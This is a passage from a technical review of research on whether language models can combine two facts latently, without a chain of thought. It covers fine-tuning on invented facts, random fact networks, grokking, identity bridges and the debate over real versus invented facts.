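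Replacing the bridge is a more precise test than suppressing it. If a researcher swaps the activity for Texas with the activity for California, a model that uses the bridge should answer "Sacramento", while a direct link from Dallas would still favour "Austin". The same test could work when the bridge is a year. If the question is who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year someone was born, changing the model's internal year from 1921 to 1930 should change its answer from Albert Einstein to C. V. Raman. If the model still answers "Einstein", it probably didn't get the name from the year.

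## Questions built on invented facts

An evaluator can invent the entities, train the model on the two facts separately and then ask the two-hop question. Because the entities are invented, no earlier text can have linked the head entity to the answer, so the evaluator doesn't have to search the training text for leaked pairs.

Some researchers fine-tune an existing language model on the invented facts, while others train a small model from scratch on those facts alone. The results range from complete failure to nearly perfect accuracy, depending on how the researchers sampled the entities and relations.

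### Fine-tuning on invented couples

Balesni and colleagues wrote 693 entity triplets about fictional characters. In each triplet, the head entity is married to the bridge entity, who was born in the answer city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names look odd because the researchers wanted each one to be a single token for Llama 3. They split the triplets into two sets:

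| | Triplets | One-hop questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 450 | Used in training | Used in training |
| Undemonstrated | 243 | Used in training | Kept for the test |

For each demonstrated triplet, the training data included two answers to the two-hop question, one with a chain of thought and one without. With 30 wordings of each question, this makes (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples. The models therefore had plenty of practice at answering two-hop questions directly, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain a failure on the other 243 triplets.

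GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B all learned the individual facts and could combine them in a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, all four scored at chance, even though the prompt included 20 worked examples and the two open models could choose only among valid answers.

Accuracy could miss a weak ability, because it depends only on the model's top choice. A model that gave the correct city five times its chance probability would still usually answer wrongly. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, the average of −log P(correct answer), which would be log 5 ≈ 1.6 lower for such a model. For Llama and Qwen, the loss was about the same on the correct answers as on answers shuffled between questions, so they found no sign of even a weak ability.

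Late recall of the bridge can't fully explain this result. If a model stored facts at random depths, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so latent accuracy should be around 50%. To enforce the right order, the researchers trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance level.

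They also tried rewarding the model during training for representing "Hay" internally at the end of "Russ's spouse". It learned to do this for the couples in the two-hop training questions but not for those in the test questions, so the experiment can't show whether recalling the bridge would have been enough.

Latent accuracy rose above zero when both facts were in the same training document. But Russ and Showing then appear together, which invented facts are meant to prevent. In one version, each document listed four couples and then the four birthplaces. A model that had learned only which cities shared a document with Russ could guess correctly 25% of the time. With eleven couples per document, accuracy fell to chance, though the loss stayed slightly better than chance.

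### One invented fact and one real fact

In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. They made 17 datasets of about 20 facts each that link fictional people to real entities, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model could already have learned from ordinary text that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no text mentioned Nadia and Odersky together.

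The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought. This raw accuracy understates how often the model combined facts it could recall. If nearly all the correct answers came from questions whose two facts the model could recall, it combined those facts roughly 0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65) = 31% of the time.

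The model's loss was well below the loss on shuffled answers. Shuffling doesn't change how often each answer appears, so a few common answers can't explain this success. But accuracy varied substantially with the kind of bridge and answer, so a different mixture of datasets would have given a different average.

In one of the datasets, people's names may still reveal the bridge entity. The paper also gives Finland as Nadia's country of birth, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. If the researchers matched other names to countries in the same way, the model could have guessed some of those bridges from the surnames, but it could not have guessed someone's favourite programming language that way.

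### From "The Two-Hop Curse" to a narrower claim

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) still use the term for models that learn a → b and b → c but can't answer a → c.

The curse does not hold for language models in general, because the experiment with real second facts is a counterexample. That experiment follows a design that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt published in December 2024, so Balesni and colleagues very probably added it after their first version.

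The current version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, makes a narrower claim. Models fail to combine two facts latently if they learned both by fine-tuning on separate documents, but they can succeed if they learned one in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues now write that language models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. They also warn that artificial experiments can produce spurious failures and that real facts can produce spurious successes.

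### Random networks of facts

Training a model from scratch lets researchers control everything it learns. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on a random network of facts. Their main setup had 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 randomly chosen relations, each leading to a random entity, for a total of 40,000 single facts. Any entity could be a head, a bridge or an answer, and none was much more common than the others, so a default answer would almost never be right.

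The model learned all 40,000 single facts. It also saw composed facts, meaning two-hop questions with their answers, but the researchers built these from only 95% of the single facts. Call those 38,000 facts practised, because the model saw them in combination, and the remaining 2,000 unpractised. The researchers then varied this ratio:

φ = composed facts in training / practised single facts

Each practised fact leads to an entity with about 19 practised facts of its own, so φ, the number of composed training facts per practised fact, can't exceed about 19. At φ = 7.2, the training data contained 273,600 composed facts, or 38% of the possible ones. The test used combinations that the model hadn't seen.

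After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of practised facts. Its accuracy on these combinations approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The improvement came sooner when φ was higher, and at φ = 18 the model reached 96.7% before it had finished fitting the training data. The number of entities made no real difference when φ stayed the same.

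Wang and colleagues explain the effect of φ by counting what the model has to store. At φ = 7.2, a model that memorizes everything must store 8.2 facts for each practised fact, the fact itself plus 7.2 composed ones. A model that combines facts needs at most two copies of each, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Training included a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less.

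Accuracy on pairs of unpractised facts was still zero after 2 million training steps. According to the same account, the model hadn't stored a copy of these facts in its upper layers because training had never required it to use them for a second hop.

The ratio may also help explain the Russ and Hay result. The demonstrated triplets had 450 composed facts for 900 single ones, so φ was only 0.5. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been too low to push the models to learn to combine facts. They add that it isn't clear whether ordinary pretraining text has a high enough ratio either.

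### Why the second fact matters more

Wang and colleagues tested pairs in which both facts were practised or neither was. In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, built a network of the same size with φ = 7.2 and tested all four combinations:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% |
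| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Almost 0% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Almost 0% |

The model could answer two-hop questions when the first fact was one it had never seen combined with another, but not when the second fact was. Zhang and colleagues argue that it failed on the second fact because one-hop questions don't train the upper layers to look up facts. The model has usually found the answer to a one-hop question by layer 5, and the layers above only turn it into output.

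In one test, researchers blocked attention in layers 6 to 8 so that the end of the question received no information from the previous position. Accuracy on one-hop questions barely changed, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero.

They also built a model whose upper four layers reused the weights of the lower four, so any fact stored in the lower layers was available for the second hop. Accuracy on pairs of unpractised facts rose to 84% in their main results, though an appendix gives 60%. Either figure supports the storage explanation, because the training data contained no composed examples of these facts.

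The same researchers repeated the test with real facts from Wikidata, again training models from scratch. Real question sets usually have too few composed facts for this. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of φ ≈ 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. To find a denser part of the database, they gave each person a score:

score = (facts leading to the person × facts starting from the person) / (sum of the two)

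Someone with 100 facts leading to them and 100 starting from them scores 50, while someone with 1,000 leading to them and 10 starting from them scores 9.9. The formula therefore ranks people who would make good bridges above people who are merely mentioned often. The researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring people, every entity directly linked to them, and the facts connecting all these entities.

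They then removed questions whose head and answer were the same. For each pair of relations, they required at least ten different answers and let no single answer account for more than 20% of the questions.

The models with reused layers scored 62% to 66% on pairs of unpractised real facts. Default answers can't explain scores this high, because a model that always gave the most common answer for each pair of relations would score at most about 20%. The models may still have answered some two-hop questions from a single fact about the head entity, since the child of someone's spouse is often their own child too. The filters the paper describes would not remove such cases.

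### Shortcuts that form during training

Lin and colleagues used much more orderly facts, with heads, bridges and answers drawn from separate sets of entities and only one second relation. The number of first relations, C, determined the difficulty. Each first relation led to its own group of bridges, so every bridge had exactly one head and one answer. The main experiments included no composed facts in the training data.

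The researchers added examples in which a bridge is its own answer, as if the model had to complete "Hay" with "Hay". They call this an identity bridge. *Identity Bridge: Enabling Implicit Reasoning via Shared Latent Memory*, listed in the references of *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), appears to be an earlier version of the same paper.

With one first relation, models failed at latent reasoning without these extra examples and reached nearly 100% accuracy with them. When the researchers included the examples for only some of the bridges, accuracy closely matched the share of bridges that had them. But accuracy fell steadily as C rose from 1 to 9 in small models built like GPT-2, Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma.

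To explain this pattern, Lin and colleagues studied a simplified model that gives each possible answer y a score by adding up one number for each part of the question:

score(y) = W(head, y) + W(first relation, y) + W(second relation, y)

In the example of Russ, Hay and Showing, training on the single facts gives Russ a high score for Hay, and Hay a high score for Showing. The identity example also gives Hay a high score for Hay. Russ and Hay now both have a high score for Hay, and training favours a table W with few independent patterns (a small nuclear norm). The table with the smallest norm copies the rest of Hay's scores to Russ, including the high score for Showing. Without the identity example, Russ and Hay have no high score in common, so none of Hay's scores are copied to Russ.

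For C = 1, Lin and colleagues prove that the simplified model succeeds with the identity examples and fails without them. The proof assumes a large number of entities and a technical condition on the form of the solution.

The simplified model answers without identifying Russ's spouse. It has formed a direct link from Russ to Showing, although the two never appeared together in training. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut. It works when each head entity has only one possible answer. If Russ also has a teacher born in another city, there are two possible cities, and the sum contains no term for Russ and "spouse" together that would favor the correct one.

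Inventing the facts therefore rules out shortcuts from earlier training, but the model can still form new ones while learning the invented facts. An evaluator can make these new shortcuts less useful by giving each head several first relations and each bridge several second relations, as in Wang and colleagues' random network.

The full transformers in the study were not always limited to this shortcut. With smaller starting weights or a stronger penalty on large weights, accuracy fell much less as C increased. The internal state for "Russ's spouse" also moved closer to the state for "Hay", which suggests that these models were learning to recall the bridge.

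This kind of shortcut could also account for some of the 20% in the experiment with Nadia. When the model learns that she likes Scala, it may link her name directly to things it associates with Scala, including Odersky. The model's answer would still depend on both facts, but it would have combined them during training rather than when it answered the question. An evaluator could test this by editing the model's fact about who created Scala and asking about Nadia again. If the answer changes, the model probably looks up the second fact when it answers.

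Lin and colleagues found some evidence of such links in larger models. They fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts from TwoHopFact, then tested them with prompts that left out the first relation and said a novel "was born in the city of". For questions a model had learned to answer, the correct city became more likely even with this shortened prompt. But as with "The spouse of Imagine is", the model may have treated the title as a reference to its author and made both hops.

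Lin and colleagues' account does not explain the failure on Russ and Hay. They argue that pretraining already teaches models to repeat words, which serves as an identity bridge. Balesni and colleagues' models were pretrained, and each of their characters had one spouse and one birthplace, the easiest case in Lin and colleagues' experiments. By this account, the models should have done well, but they scored at chance.

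### The dispute over real and invented facts

The main concern about fine-tuning on invented facts is that a model may store them differently from facts it learned in pretraining. Stevie Wonder appears in thousands of contexts in pretraining text, whereas the invented person Hay has only a spouse and a birthplace. If this difference matters, a model's failure on two-hop questions about Hay is poor evidence that it would fail on similar questions about Stevie Wonder.

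Balesni and colleagues reply that the models learned the facts and not just particular sentences, because they were trained on 30 wordings of each fact and could use the facts in a chain of thought. They also point to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't recall A when given B. The curse affects facts learned in pretraining and in fine-tuning, which suggests that models store both kinds similarly.

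The chain-of-thought result is weaker support than it seems, because once the model has written "Hay", it can look up the birthplace in its lower layers. A latent second hop requires retrieving the same fact in the upper layers, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model can recall a fact perfectly without being able to use it in those layers.

Balesni and colleagues object that experiments that train models from scratch use small models, questions only three tokens long, and far more repetition than large language models get. Wang and colleagues accept that their setup is somewhat removed from practice, but argue that a solid result from a controlled experiment is worth more than a claim about realistic models that rests on poorly controlled data.

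Researchers who use real facts can say they measure what deployed models do. They can't completely rule out memorized answers, but filtering and combinations as unusual as the ones Greenblatt used make these less likely. Even with real facts, many of the 19 models that Balesni and colleagues tested had zero latent accuracy in most categories.

The results from real and invented facts may be compatible. If models need practice with the second fact, they should fail with Hay, whose birthplace appears in no composed fact. The same need could also explain the gap between countries and years on SOCRATES if, as Yang and colleagues suggest, training text combines facts about countries more often than facts about years. But nobody has checked this by counting composed facts in pretraining text.

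### What the mixed design adds

Inventing one fact and keeping the other real excludes any earlier link between head and answer, while the model still has to use a fact it learned in pretraining. The four possible designs compare as follows:

| | Second fact real | Second fact invented |
|---|---|---|
| First fact real | Memorized answers possible | Failure expected, if practice with the second fact is necessary |
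| First fact invented | About 20% correct | Chance |

The simplest storage explanation is unlikely, because if models couldn't combine fine-tuned facts with anything, they would have failed the questions about Nadia too. But Balesni and colleagues invented only first facts in this design, and Zhang and colleagues found that the second fact matters more. A useful comparison would keep the first fact real and invent the second. For example, an evaluator could teach a model that Stevie Wonder's piano tuner is an invented person called Orla Venn, then ask who tunes the piano of the singer of "Superstition".

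Invented heads would also make it easier to compare countries and years as bridges. An evaluator could give each invented person a random birth country and birth year, and ask the same model about both. The heads would then be equally unfamiliar for both kinds of question, and the model couldn't guess the country from a name more often than chance. The evaluator could also ask for the capital of the birth country, which the co-occurrence filter rules out for real celebrities.
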